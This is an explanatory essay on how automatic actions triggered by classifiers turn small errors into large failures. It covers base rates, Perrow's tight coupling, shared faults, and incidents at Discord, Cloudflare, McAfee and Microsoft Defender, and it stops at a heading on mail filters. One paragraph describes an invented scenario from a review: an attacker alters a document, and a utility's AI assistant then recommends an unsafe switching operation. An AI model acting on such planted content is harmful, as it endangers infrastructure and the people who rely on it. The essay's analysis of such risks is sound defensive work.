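# Automatic actions driven by AI classifiers: how small errors become system-wide failures

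## From a classifier's score to an automatic action

A classifier sorts cases into classes, usually by giving each case a score and comparing it with a threshold. Companies run classifiers over emails, payments, login attempts, uploaded pictures and requests to websites, mostly to find a small number of harmful cases among many harmless ones. In some organisations, a person reads the result and decides what to do. In others, software automatically deletes the picture, quarantines the email or closes the account, and the owner finds out afterwards. This saves time and labour, but it also turns the classifier's errors into wrong actions without giving anyone a chance to catch them first.

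### One image through the chain

Suppose someone uploads a holiday photograph of people on a beach to a large platform. In the first stage listed in *What is content moderation and how does it use personal information?*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the platform compares the upload with a database of material it already prohibits, which doesn't require a classifier. Yelp (2024), the reviews site, does this for videos with similarity hashes, short codes that are nearly the same for files that look alike. Its software automatically discards any match. The beach photograph is new, so it matches nothing and goes to the classifier.

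The classifier's input is the picture, sometimes with facts about the account that posted it. The classifier derives features from this input. Cloudflare (2025), which carries and protects traffic for other firms' websites, defines a feature as an individual trait that a machine learning model uses to make its prediction. Its own model for spotting automated visitors uses about 60 features. For a photograph, the features are numerical patterns that the model computes from the pixels.

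The model turns the features into a score, say 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1 for "sexual content". Transloadit, a vendor of file-processing services, warns its customers that a score measures how strongly the input resembles what the model learned. A score of 0.91 therefore does not mean a 91% chance that the picture breaks the rules. Scores from two models are also rarely interchangeable.

The platform has set its threshold at 0.9. The photograph scores above that, so the classifier flags it as belonging to the class it is meant to detect. The flag changes nothing until the platform applies a rule to it. In its post on an outage of 5 December, Cloudflare (2025) describes a rule as a filter that selects some traffic and an action to apply to it, such as "block" or "log". The platform's rule might remove every flagged picture and add a strike to the account. A different rule would only put the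 picture in a queue for a moderator.

Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation log, visibly separates labelling a post from acting on it. Its moderation service attaches a label to the post, and each label has a default action (hide, warn or ignore) that users can change. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) found that the "porn" label arrived after a median delay of 7.1 seconds.

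On the platform in the example, the photograph also disappears within seconds. This is an automatic response, an action that software takes against a case because of a flag, without a further decision. Engineers would call the flag and the removal tightly coupled, because one follows the other with little delay, slack or chance to intervene. The ICO's *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?* treats the removal of everything above a confidence score as a "solely automated" decision, but not exact matching against a list of known illegal links, because people decided beforehand what belongs on the list.

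The last stage is the appeal. The owner complains, and a moderator reviews the beach picture and restores it. In *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, a guide based on his work at Google, Bursztein (2018) counts appeals among the "catch-up mechanisms" that every classifier needs because none is perfect. But appeals help only owners who notice the removal and object, and the picture stays down until it is restored.

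### Two errors and one threshold

The beach photograph was a false positive, a harmless case that the classifier flagged. A false negative is a harmful case that the classifier does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags.

Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed detections, and lowering it does the opposite. At 0.95 instead of 0.9, the beach photograph would have stayed up, but so would a pornographic picture with a score of 0.93. A threshold of 0 misses nothing because everything is flagged, while a threshold above the highest possible score produces no false positives because nothing is flagged. Between these extremes, each further cut in one error raises the other by more. Bursztein gives an invented example in which cutting one error from 0.3%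 to 0.2% might raise the other only from 0.3% to 0.42%, while cutting it further, to 0.1%, might raise the other to 2%.

The right threshold for automatic action depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Gmail users mind losing an important email far more than deleting an occasional advertisement. According to Bursztein (2018), Google therefore tuned its spam classifier to put 0.05% of good mail in the spam folder and let 0.1% of spam into the inbox.

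Few classifiers perform that well. Singh and colleagues checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky's service had labelled and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. In 1,000 random posts, they found 4.5 times as many harmful posts as the service had, which put its recall at 22.2%. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) also reports higher precision than recall. At a threshold of 0.5, OpenAI's moderation classifier reached 98.2% precision and 30.4% recall on sexual images. Those test images were AI-generated, and the share of harmful images among them may differ from the share on a live platform.

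The share of tweets that are hateful matters a great deal, and *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates it at 0.29%. The estimate comes from 540,000 tweets, sampled to represent a full day on Twitter and annotated by native speakers. None of the classifiers tested on these tweets had a threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. Most of the tweets they wrongly flagged were rude but not hateful, and such tweets are common on the platform.

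### The base rate

The base rate is the share of cases that really belong to the target class. When it is very low, most flags are wrong even if the classifier is excellent. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of this problem for automated detection. It covers software that searches a computer system's records for break-ins.

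He starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. One person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has, in spite of the 99%, only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy outnumber the sick so heavily that 1% of them makes a far larger group than all the sick together. The general formula follows from Bayes' theorem. With base rate *b*, detection rate *d* and false positive rate *f* (the share of harmless cases that the classifier flags):

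precision = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a platform receives 10 million uploads a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful uploads and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest. These numbers are invented and chosen to favor the classifier.

| Uploads per day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

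Of roughly 10,095 flags, 95 are right, a precision of about 0.9%. If the platform removes everything the classifier flags, it removes about 10,000 harmless uploads a day, even though the classifier handles 99.9% of harmless uploads correctly.

Catching more harmful uploads would barely raise the classifier's precision, which would still be only 1% if it caught all 100. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth of its current level would leave 1,000 wrong flags and raise the precision to almost 9%. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than 95 harmless uploads a day, about one in every 105,000.

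Axelsson reached the same result for a small computer installation with a million log records a day and two break-ins that leave ten records each. Even if a detector caught every break-in, only about 2% of its alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. For two thirds to be real, the rate would have to fall to one in 100,000. He concluded that the limiting factor is the ability to suppress false alarms, not the ability to recognise intrusions. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, since hardly anyone had published real figures.

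The 0.9% precision applies only to rare harms. If the same classifier were used to detect hateful tweets, which Tonneau and colleagues found to be 0.29% of tweets, its precision would be about 73%. For violent hate speech, which they put at 0.025%, it would be about 19%. Real hate speech classifiers have much higher error rates than those assumed here, so their precision would be lower. If half of all uploads were harmful, the precision would be 99.9%. A company that tests its classifier on a set of pictures of which half are harmful will therefore measure a precision that is almost no guide to its precision after launch.

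Low precision also doesn't settle whether to act, because some wrong actions do more harm than others. A hundred wrong warning labels for each dangerous picture might be acceptable, but a hundred wrongly closed accounts would be hard to defend. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

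### Response and closure

So far the flag has been what sets things in motion. A classifier can also bring things to an end. Suppose another user reports a picture as abusive, and a classifier scores the report, finds nothing in it and marks it as resolved. This is automatic closure: the ending of an inquiry, such as an alert, a report or an appeal, because a classifier found nothing there. (Closing an *account* is a response, in spite of the word.)

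Automatic responses and automatic closures do damage through opposite errors. In an automatic response, false positives do the harm, because someone who did nothing wrong loses a picture or an account. A false negative leaves a harmful picture up, as it would have been without a classifier, and other users can still report it. In automatic closure, the harm comes from false negatives, which end the inquiry into a justified report and leave nobody with a reason to look again. A false positive only keeps a pointless inquiry open and wastes some of a moderator's time.

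The base rate also works differently in the two cases. On the example platform, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 99.999% of uploads. Axelsson noticed this "base-rate fallacy in reverse" in intrusion detection, where real intrusions are so rare that the absence of an alarm is nearly always correct, whatever the detection rate. A closure system can therefore be right almost every time and still miss every case that mattered.

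The meaning of "false positive" depends on which class a classifier is meant to detect, so comparing error rates in the literature requires checking this first. Bursztein's main example is a system that lets locked-out users back into their accounts. It is meant to detect the rightful owner, so a false positive is a hacker who is let in.

### Degrees of automation

An action can be automatic to different degrees. The usual framework comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which was written to provide an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It distinguishes acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out, each of which can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic. On an upload platform, the first two are nearly always automatic.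 The selection and execution of the action vary, and four degrees of automation are enough to describe them for most purposes.

1. **Advice only.** The classifier's output informs a person, who decides what to do. The "annotate only" setting in Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the documentation for a service that runs OpenAI's models, works like this: the customer receives the classifier's finding, and the service blocks nothing.
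2. **Action after approval.** The software proposes to remove the photograph and waits until a moderator agrees.
3. **Action unless vetoed.** The software announces the removal, for example an hour ahead, and carries it out if nobody objects.
4. **Action without review.** The photograph is gone as soon as the flag appears.

Approval and veto look alike on paper, since a moderator can stop the removal under either. They differ in what happens when nobody looks, which with 10,000 flags a day will be often. Under approval the photograph stays up, and under veto it goes. (Approval has weaknesses of its own, because a moderator who sees a hundred wrong flags for each right one may stop reading them.)

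A classifier's scores can be useful even when they are too inaccurate to trigger automatic action. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of all hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. They therefore recommend using the scores to decide what moderators read first, and leaving removal decisions to the moderators.

One organisation can use several degrees of automation at once. On Bluesky, the delay is seven seconds for "porn" and a median of 8.4 days for "rude". Singh and colleagues take the longer delay as a sign that people are involved. This evidence is indirect, but it matches Bluesky's description of its own process.

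### When the classifier itself fails

All of this assumes that the classifier returns a score. If it crashes or runs too slowly, the system still has to handle the upload. It can let all such uploads through (failing open) or block them all (failing closed).

Microsoft's filter fails open, at least according to a 2024 version of its documentation. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the customer's request goes through unfiltered, and an error message in the response records this. Cloudflare's bot detection failed closed on 18 November 2025. A database change had doubled the size of the file that lists the model's features, and the software that read the file could not handle the larger size. On the newer version of Cloudflare's system, visitors to websites that depended on the bot detection got an error page. The fault was in ordinary software, not in how the model classified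 traffic. The blocking does not look like a deliberate precaution, since Cloudflare later called this kind of error handling "incorrectly applied".

If uploads arrive evenly through the day, the example platform receives about 417,000 during an hour without a classifier, of which about four are harmful. Failing open publishes those four, while failing closed stops them but also holds up everything else. Which is worse depends on what the four contain, and a platform may well want different policies for different kinds of harm. A platform can also put off the choice by using the last file that worked. Cloudflare's *Code Orange*, a 2026 account of the company's repairs, calls this "fail stale". If the new file is unreadable, bot detection continues with the last working one, and it fails open only if no such file is available.

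## What makes a coupling tight

The sociologist Charles Perrow made "tight coupling" a common term in the study of accidents with his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). The book grew out of a paper he wrote about Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear power plant where a few small failures nearly caused a disaster in 1979, melting more than half of a reactor core. Perrow blamed partly the way the plant's parts interacted and partly tight coupling, by which he meant the lack of time and room between one step and the next.

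### Four questions about a workflow

Perrow contrasts tight and loose coupling in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory. In a tightly coupled process, people cannot delay steps or change their order, and only one method reaches the goal. There is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff, and there are few substitutes if any of these are missing. In a loosely coupled process, people can delay a step, change the order or use another method. His example is a university, where a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and the administration can delay or retract a mistaken decision.

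A tightly coupled organisation has only the buffers and substitutes that its designers put in, whereas a loosely coupled one also has some that nobody planned. Automatic responses are an extreme case of tight coupling. A clerk who finds a holiday picture in a pile of pornography can put it aside and ask a colleague even if no procedure mentions this, but software can put it aside only if someone has written the code to do so.

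Perrow had reactors and chemical plants in mind, so his features need some adapting to apply to classifiers. They become four questions about the link between a flag and the action that follows it.

How tight a coupling is depends partly on how long the system waits before acting. The example platform removed the beach photograph within seconds. Suppose it instead gave moderators an hour to veto each removal. Its classifier produces about 10,100 flags a day, or 420 an hour. A moderator who spends 30 seconds on each picture can review 120 an hour, so the platform needs four moderators on duty around the clock. If it has only one, the delay makes no difference for about 300 pictures an hour, which are removed without anyone having looked at them.

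A coupling is tighter when nobody can stop the action. To stop it, a person must see the case in time, have permission to halt it and have a control that works. A support agent, for example, may see that an account will close at midnight but have no button for cancelling the closure. In software, a sequence is fixed in Perrow's sense if nobody can insert a step between the flag and the ban, however long the gap.

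A coupling is tighter when the action is harder to undo. Perrow doesn't list reversibility as a separate feature, though his university example includes a decision that is retracted. A platform can restore a picture it has hidden, but not one whose only copy it has deleted. Many cases fall in between. A user who gets an account back after two months has still lost the use of it for that time, so "any moderator can restore it within a day" describes a much looser coupling than "we can restore it in principle".

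A coupling is also tighter when other things depend on what the action removes and there is no substitute for it, in Perrow's sense. Losing one holiday picture does its owner little harm, but a closed account may also be the owner's login for a dozen other services, which is one way a single wrong action can cause others.

The answers describe one link between a flag and an action, but the same flag can have several. A platform might hide a flagged picture immediately, add a strike to the account the next day, and close the account only if a moderator agrees. Calling the whole platform tightly coupled would ignore these differences.

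### Automation, speed and complexity

Automation and tight coupling can each exist without the other, though they are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Gmail's spam filter is automated but loosely coupled. It moves a message to the spam folder in moments without asking anyone, but the recipient can move it back. If a moderator instead gets a list of accounts every morning and has to close each one by hand before noon, with no authority to skip any, the coupling is as tight as if software closed them.

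A tight coupling can also be slow. For example, if a platform erases a closed account's data after 30 days and cannot cancel the erasure, the link between closure and erasure is tight despite the delay.

Complexity, in Perrow's sense, is about how parts affect one another. The features he lists include feedback loops, interacting controls, connections through a common component, and operators who have to infer the state of the system from indirect signs. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a US health agency's summary of his book, calls a system complex when no single operator can immediately foresee what an action will lead to, and tightly coupled when a process, once started, has to finish within a certain time. By these definitions, many health care organisations are complex, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled. Perrow's example of a complex but loosely coupled system is a university. His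 example of the opposite is a dam, where engineers can understand the failure of one part well enough but cannot isolate it, so other parts fail in turn.

Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 involved both complexity and tight coupling. A database change led to error pages on other companies' websites, which is the kind of interaction between distant parts that Perrow meant by complexity. The coupling was tight because the traffic software had no substitute for the oversized file. The later "fail stale" repair loosens the coupling by providing one.

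### Why Perrow expected accidents anyway

Perrow's theory is more than a pair of definitions. He argued that some systems will have serious accidents no matter how hard people try to prevent them. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nothing that people design, build and run is perfect. Equipment, procedures and operators all fail now and then, and so do designs, which is why engineers add alarms and backups.
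2. In a complex system, two or more failures can combine in a way that no designer foresaw and no training covered. The combination can defeat the safeguards and leave the operators baffled.
3. In a tightly coupled system, the trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening or cut off the part where it began.
4. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore have some accidents that no amount of care would have prevented.

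"Normal" here means that such accidents are inherent in the system. Perrow expected them to be rare, since several things have to go wrong together.

Three Mile Island is Perrow's model case. Four things failed. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with each failure separately, but together the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. The rest of the core might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

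The conclusion depends on both complexity and tight coupling. Failures in a complex but loosely coupled system are puzzling, but operators have time to work them out. A tightly coupled but simple system, like the dam, can fail terribly, but usually from causes that engineers could have understood and prevented.

Perrow thought better management couldn't easily solve this, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of management. Tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top of the organisation can see the whole system. Complex systems need the people nearest the machinery to make decisions, because only they can make sense of an odd interaction. He saw no clear way to have both without a massive redesign that would reduce efficiency. For systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, he recommended redesigning them to be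 simpler and more loosely coupled, scaling them back or giving them up.

Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, limits the term "normal accident" to accidents in which everyone tries very hard to play safe. He excludes Chernobyl, Bhopal and Fukushima because he blames them on management failures. Fukushima's operating company, for example, had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. In his view, complexity and coupling made these disasters worse but did not cause them.

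### The critics

The best-known opposition to Perrow came from researchers on "high-reliability organisations", among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers. *Organizing for Reliability* describes the organisations that interested them as complex, short of time and engaged in risky work, yet in the best cases nearly free of error. The researchers credited technical skill, a high priority on safety, constant attention to small problems, and front-line workers who knew the technology well enough to break a foolish rule in a crisis. If such organisations exist, good habits can prevent accidents that Perrow said no effort could prevent.

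Perrow responded by citing Scott Sagan, who tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system and found high-reliability theory inadequate. But Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Sagan's cases could show either that the military was lucky or that its defences worked well. A long safe record doesn't settle the dispute either, because Perrow predicted that the accidents would be rare.

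Leveson and her co-authors, who approach safety from engineering, have a better answer to the high-reliability researchers, which is that air traffic control isn't tightly coupled. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors, restricted the handover of aircraft between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it does harm. Perrow likewise says that separation rules loosened the system. The example is therefore evidence that people can loosen a coupling on purpose and that the result can be very safe, rather than evidence that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe.

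Leveson and colleagues also criticize Perrow. He placed whole industries on a chart of complexity and coupling, with nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most dangerous. Yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident, airliners rarely crashed, and mining, which he placed much lower, has always been dangerous. Designs also differ within an industry. Perrow counted space missions as tightly coupled, although spacecraft designers deliberately choose loosely coupled, conservative designs. Leveson and colleagues quote a footnote in which Perrow admits that he may have judged an industry's coupling partly by how often it had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

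Some of this criticism is mistaken. They count chemical plants as part of manufacturing, which they say Perrow wrongly thought safe, but Perrow names chemical plants among his complex and tightly coupled systems. He also cites a study by Wolf and Berniker that measured both properties in such plants and, he says, supported the theory. He attributes mining accidents to ordinary failures of single components, so a high accident rate in mining is not a counterexample.

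That defence leaves the theory covering very few accidents, which is Hopkins's first criticism in *The limits of normal accident theory*. He adds that Perrow's concepts are too poorly defined to show what the theory covers, that the theory seems wrong in some crucial respects, and that attempts to extend it with group interests and power replace it instead. Perrow concedes the narrow scope and calls component failures "vastly more frequent". He welcomes the additions, which came partly from Sagan, as a further reason to expect accidents. Hopkins seems to be right about these additions. If an accident happened because managers put production before safety, coupling and complexity explain less of it than the theory implies.

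Despite their objections to Perrow's theory, Leveson and colleagues call its identification of complexity and coupling as marks of risky design a substantial contribution, and that part is enough for the study of classifiers. They also point out that nobody can change the properties of a nuclear reaction, but engineers choose how tightly to couple the plant that uses it. Nearly all of the coupling in an account ban is chosen in this way, since nothing about a holiday picture forces a platform to act within seconds. The case for acting at once is much stronger when a payment is about to leave a bank. Perrow's pessimism therefore applies less to most automatic responses than to a reactor, because companies could loosen the coupling if they accepted the loss of efficiency that often comes with it.

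Both sides distrust backups, though adding one is often the first idea for making a system safer. On the space shuttle *Challenger*, the failure of a primary O-ring, a seal in the booster rocket, led to the failure of the secondary one. Managers had been more willing to launch in cold weather because they believed the second seal would hold. A platform that runs a second classifier over flagged pictures may gain just as little safety if both models make the same mistakes.

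### Links through shared models

Perrow came to think he had overestimated how tightly the wider world was coupled. When the year 2000 arrived, date errors caused many computer failures, but a broken cash machine or traffic light did not bring down other systems. He concluded that his theory suited single systems, such as one plant or one aircraft, and that these might be only loosely coupled to each other.

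Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) make an argument close to Perrow's in *SoK*, a review of research on frontier AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water. Operators used to secure these systems on the assumption that networks were separate and that people made decisions at human speed. *SoK* argues that general-purpose AI weakens both assumptions. Organisations with no physical connection may rely on the same model, software or data, so a local failure can spread between them.

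In one worked scenario, an electricity company's AI assistant reads a document that an attacker has altered and recommends an unsafe switching operation. The operator, who is tired of alerts and short of time, accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the same false information. The coupling is tight even though a person approved the action, because under those conditions she had no real opportunity to refuse.

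The scenario is invented, and the review organises existing literature without measuring how often such things happen. The review also concerns systems that recommend and plan more than classifiers that sort, but one of its criteria applies directly to classifiers. This is "detection-to-containment latency", the time between noticing a failure and confining it. Whether a delay before an automatic action is long enough depends on how quickly staff can respond. An hour between flag and action is plenty if they can recognise and halt a faulty batch in ten minutes, but far too little if they need a day.

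### Discord, May to July 2026

Discord, a chat platform, wrongly banned more than 8,000 accounts in the spring and summer of 2026. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. Discord's systems compare uploads with known harmful material. This matching produces false positives, so a member of staff reviews each flagged upload. The account should be blocked from uploading during the review, but a bug banned it instead. When staff cleared the accounts, the same bug stopped the bans from lifting. Discord counted about 8,200 affected accounts from May until the week before its statement (its chief technology officer said about 8,000), plus 200 over the final weekend.

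The four questions get quite different answers for the procedure that Discord designed and for the one that it ran:

| | As designed | As it ran |
|---|---|---|
| How long before a ban? | Until staff had reviewed the upload | No wait for the review |
| Who could stop it? | The reviewer | Nobody reviewing the case |
| Could someone undo it? | The pause was to end once staff cleared the account | Clearing the account did not lift the ban |
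| What did the owner lose meanwhile? | Uploads | The whole account |

The link between a match and a ban was thus designed to be loose but was tight in operation. Reviewers were still in place, but the bug removed the effect of their decisions, so an auditor who only checked whether a person reviewed each case could have found nothing wrong. Even the design had one tight link, because the pause on uploads came before any review. Discord overlooked this pause when it gave the assurance that staff always review "before any action is taken", although a short pause is mild compared with a ban.

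Several reports describe the fault differently from Discord. LEVEL UP's *Discord Unknowingly Banned Thousands of Users for Weeks* (2026) and the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026) both describe the glitch as bypassing human review. In Discord's account, human review took place, but it came too late to prevent the ban and could not end it. This account comes from the company itself, but it is more detailed than the others and explains why the bans outlasted the reviews.

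Both of those reports also call the system AI, but Discord spoke only of similarity matching. Gizmodo's *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (2026) observes that the company seemed to avoid the term "AI", though it had earlier published posts about using machine learning against child abuse material. A Reddit user suspected perceptual hashing. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) explains that this method turns a picture grey, shrinks it and records how bright each small square is compared with its neighbours. Discord has not confirmed that it uses perceptual hashing, though a chessboard could plausibly cause trouble for such a method. Any similarity matching needs a limit for how alike two pictures must be, so the system acted as a classifier in the broad sense, whether or not it was trained on data. The matching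 method matters little for the coupling, since the bug lay in what happened after the match.

The headlines about grids are slightly misleading, too. According to the technology chief's statement, only the 200 accounts banned on the last weekend had posted grid-like images, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. The other 8,000 or so had posted other harmless pictures. Those earlier bans averaged at least 120 a day, so the weekend that got Discord's attention probably had no more bans per day than the weeks before it. Discord likely noticed then because users could now see a pattern and compare their cases. The total was also small for a platform with more than 200 million monthly users, at about one account in 24,000.

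Whether this was a normal accident in Perrow's sense is debatable. The false matches and the bug had to coincide, which looks like the interacting failures he describes. A false match alone would have meant a pause for the user, and the bug alone would mostly have banned people whom the staff were going to ban anyway. But Discord admitted that it should have caught the problem sooner, and nothing in its account suggests an interaction that engineers could not have understood. By the strict standard of 2012, it was an avoidable accident. The narrower idea of tight coupling is enough to explain why harmless false matches became bans that could last for weeks.

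It is also unclear how completely Discord undid the damage. The company said it had unbanned everyone affected. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026) mentions that a community note, a correction written by users of X, disputed this under Discord's post. LEVEL UP also found people in the comments who said they were still locked out, though some of them may have lost their accounts for other reasons. Discord could have discovered the original fault in May simply by checking whether the owner of an account that staff had just cleared could log in.

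## One fault, many wrong actions at once

Discord's bug caused about 8,200 bans for harmless uploads, but no ban caused another. Lifting the first ban within the hour would not have prevented the rest. This is typical of a shared fault, a single defect that makes many decisions wrong at the same time. In a cascade, one failure or wrong action causes the next, so undoing the first one early enough can prevent the others. Undoing wrong actions one at a time achieves little against a shared fault until someone removes the defect.

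### The same average, a different worst day

Suppose a classifier makes *N* = 10,000 decisions a day and gets each one wrong with probability *p* = 0.001. The average is 10 errors a day. How far a particular day strays from 10 depends on the correlation *r* between errors. It is 0 if an error in one decision tells us nothing about the others, and 1 if all the decisions are right or wrong together. If every pair of decisions has the same correlation, the number of errors has this variance:

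variance = *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*]

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent errors, since each decision contributes *p*(1 − *p*). The bracket adds the effect of correlation between errors. For each decision, each of the *N* − 1 others adds *r* times as much variance as the decision itself.

With *r* = 0, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 3, so most days have between 4 and 16 errors. With *r* = 0.01, it is about 32. Nobody would notice a correlation of 0.01 by looking at two decisions, but it adds to the variance for every pair of decisions, and 10,000 decisions form about 50 million pairs.

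Even the standard deviation isn't enough to tell how many errors happen on a bad day. Each invented pattern below has an average of 10 errors a day, so the classifier is 99.9% accurate in all of them.

| Pattern | Errors on an ordinary day | Errors on a bad day | *r* | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | about 10 | no separate bad days | 0 | 3 |
| Small fault, one day in 11 | 0 | about 110 | 0.01 | 32 |
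| Total fault, one day in 100,000 | about 10 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 32 |
| Total fault, one day in 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 1 | 316 |

A company would discover the small fault within a few weeks. It would probably never see the total fault that occurs once in 100,000 days (274 years), and it could not learn from a trial of ordinary length whether that fault occurs once in 100,000 days or once in 1,000.

Whether the bunching matters depends on the harm. If the errors are wrong warning labels on photographs, 110 labels on one day do about as much harm as 10 a day for 11 days. A burst can be easier to fix, because people notice it and a single correction may reverse the whole batch.

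Harm often grows faster than the number of errors, because one error can disable the backup for another. Someone whose computer breaks can borrow a colleague's, but work stops if every computer in the office is broken. If harm grew with the square of the number of errors, a correlation of 0.01 between errors would make expected daily harm about ten times as large as with independent errors, at the same average accuracy.

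Limited capacity for corrections has a similar effect. Suppose a support team can reverse 20 wrong actions a day, twice the average daily number. If errors are independent, the team hardly ever falls behind. But if 110 errors arrive on one day, the last owners wait until the sixth day for a correction. After a total fault, the team needs 500 days to reverse all the wrong actions.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

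Cloudflare's outage began with a change to database permissions. According to Cloudflare, its engineers made the change at 11:05 UTC so that the database's users could see the details of some underlying tables, which they could already access indirectly. The engineers wanted finer control over database queries.

The program that builds the feature file for bot detection queries this database for a list of columns. The query specified the table but not the database. Before the change, it returned columns from only one database. Afterwards it also returned columns from the underlying tables, so the list contained duplicates, which the program wrote into the file as additional features.

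The proxy, the software that handles visitors' requests, reserves memory for the features in advance and therefore accepts at most 200. The model had used about 60, but the new file contained more than 200. (Cloudflare describes the file as doubled in size, though the number of features must have more than tripled.) The newer version of the proxy could not handle the excess and crashed.

The program built a new file every five minutes and sent it to the entire network, because bot operators change their tactics quickly. Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, so at first a file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database handled the query. Even so, each bad file went to the whole network. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on measurements from outside Cloudflare, describes how a request to the same site might succeed at 11:35, fail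 at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45.

This recovery every few minutes misled the staff into suspecting an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, had also gone down by coincidence. The defect first caused errors in customers' traffic at 11:28 and kept causing failures for three hours. Staff stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had an old, working file in place by 14:30.

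The older version of the proxy kept running but wrongly gave every request a bot score of zero. Low scores on Cloudflare's scale mean a visitor is probably a bot, so a customer's rule that blocked scores below 30, for example, now blocked everyone. Customers who did not use the score in their rules noticed nothing.

The model had produced no valid score for these visitors, rather than a wrong one, and the customers' rules treated the missing score as a sign that they were bots. On a website with such a rule, every human visitor became a false positive, so the errors were almost perfectly correlated. Testing the model's accuracy the day before could not have predicted this. A separate value for "no score" would have let each customer decide beforehand whether to admit such visitors.

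ThousandEyes calls the outage's impact "cascading", and gives the example of a user whose email, project software and customer database all fail at once. If all three fail because they use Cloudflare, this is a shared fault, since none of them brought down the others. The outage also caused real cascades. After the repair, for instance, a backlog of login attempts overloaded Cloudflare's own dashboard until about 15:30.

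From about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem, a growing number of customers bypassed it by directing visitors straight to their own servers. X did this at around 13:40 and became reachable again, although the network delay measured from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds. These customers also temporarily gave up Cloudflare's bot detection, which they evidently considered better than receiving no traffic.

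### Antivirus updates

Antivirus software is particularly exposed to shared faults because a vendor sends the same definitions of harmful files to all its customers' computers, where the software acts on them automatically. On 21 April 2010, McAfee released definition update 5958. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, reported in its alert *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010) that the update identified svchost.exe, a legitimate Windows file, as malicious on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3.

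The software automatically quarantined the file. Windows cannot run properly without it, so the computers kept restarting, as Microsoft (2010) warned its customers. McAfee described the problem much more mildly, as "moderate to significant performance issues" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs*).

Each computer failed by acting on the update itself, not by catching the problem from another computer. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, noted that McAfee's tool for updating a company's computers from one place seemed to have spread the bad definitions faster. The same tool could not undo the damage, because the affected computers had lost their network connection. McAfee soon withdrew the update, but this could only protect computers that had not yet acted on it.

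A similar fault occurred in 2026 with Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows. Attackers had obtained certificates from DigiCert, a company whose certificates are used to verify websites and programs. Microsoft responded on 30 April with an update meant to detect malicious certificates (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*). The detection logic was too broad and also matched some of DigiCert's legitimate root certificates, which Windows uses to decide which other certificates to trust.

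According to *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert root certificates as malware*, a notice from a government response team, Defender automatically quarantined the certificates, which could make a computer distrust legitimate websites and software. Underhill found that some organisations took the alerts for real infections and rebuilt whole systems.

A single fault caused the errors in both the McAfee and Microsoft cases, but only Microsoft could also reverse them centrally, because a corrected update could still reach the computers. *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* (Hanspal, 2026), DigiCert's statement, told customers to expect the update to restore the certificates automatically. This did not help organisations that had already rebuilt their systems.

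Neither account mentions a learned model. The definitions were too broad. Palo Alto Networks' *Content 9104 Pulled Out* (2026) describes a rule with the same fault. It was supposed to stop attackers from hiding commands in the names that devices give themselves on a network, but it also matched harmless names containing the same strings of characters, and so blocked legitimate traffic for many customers.

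### Mail filters

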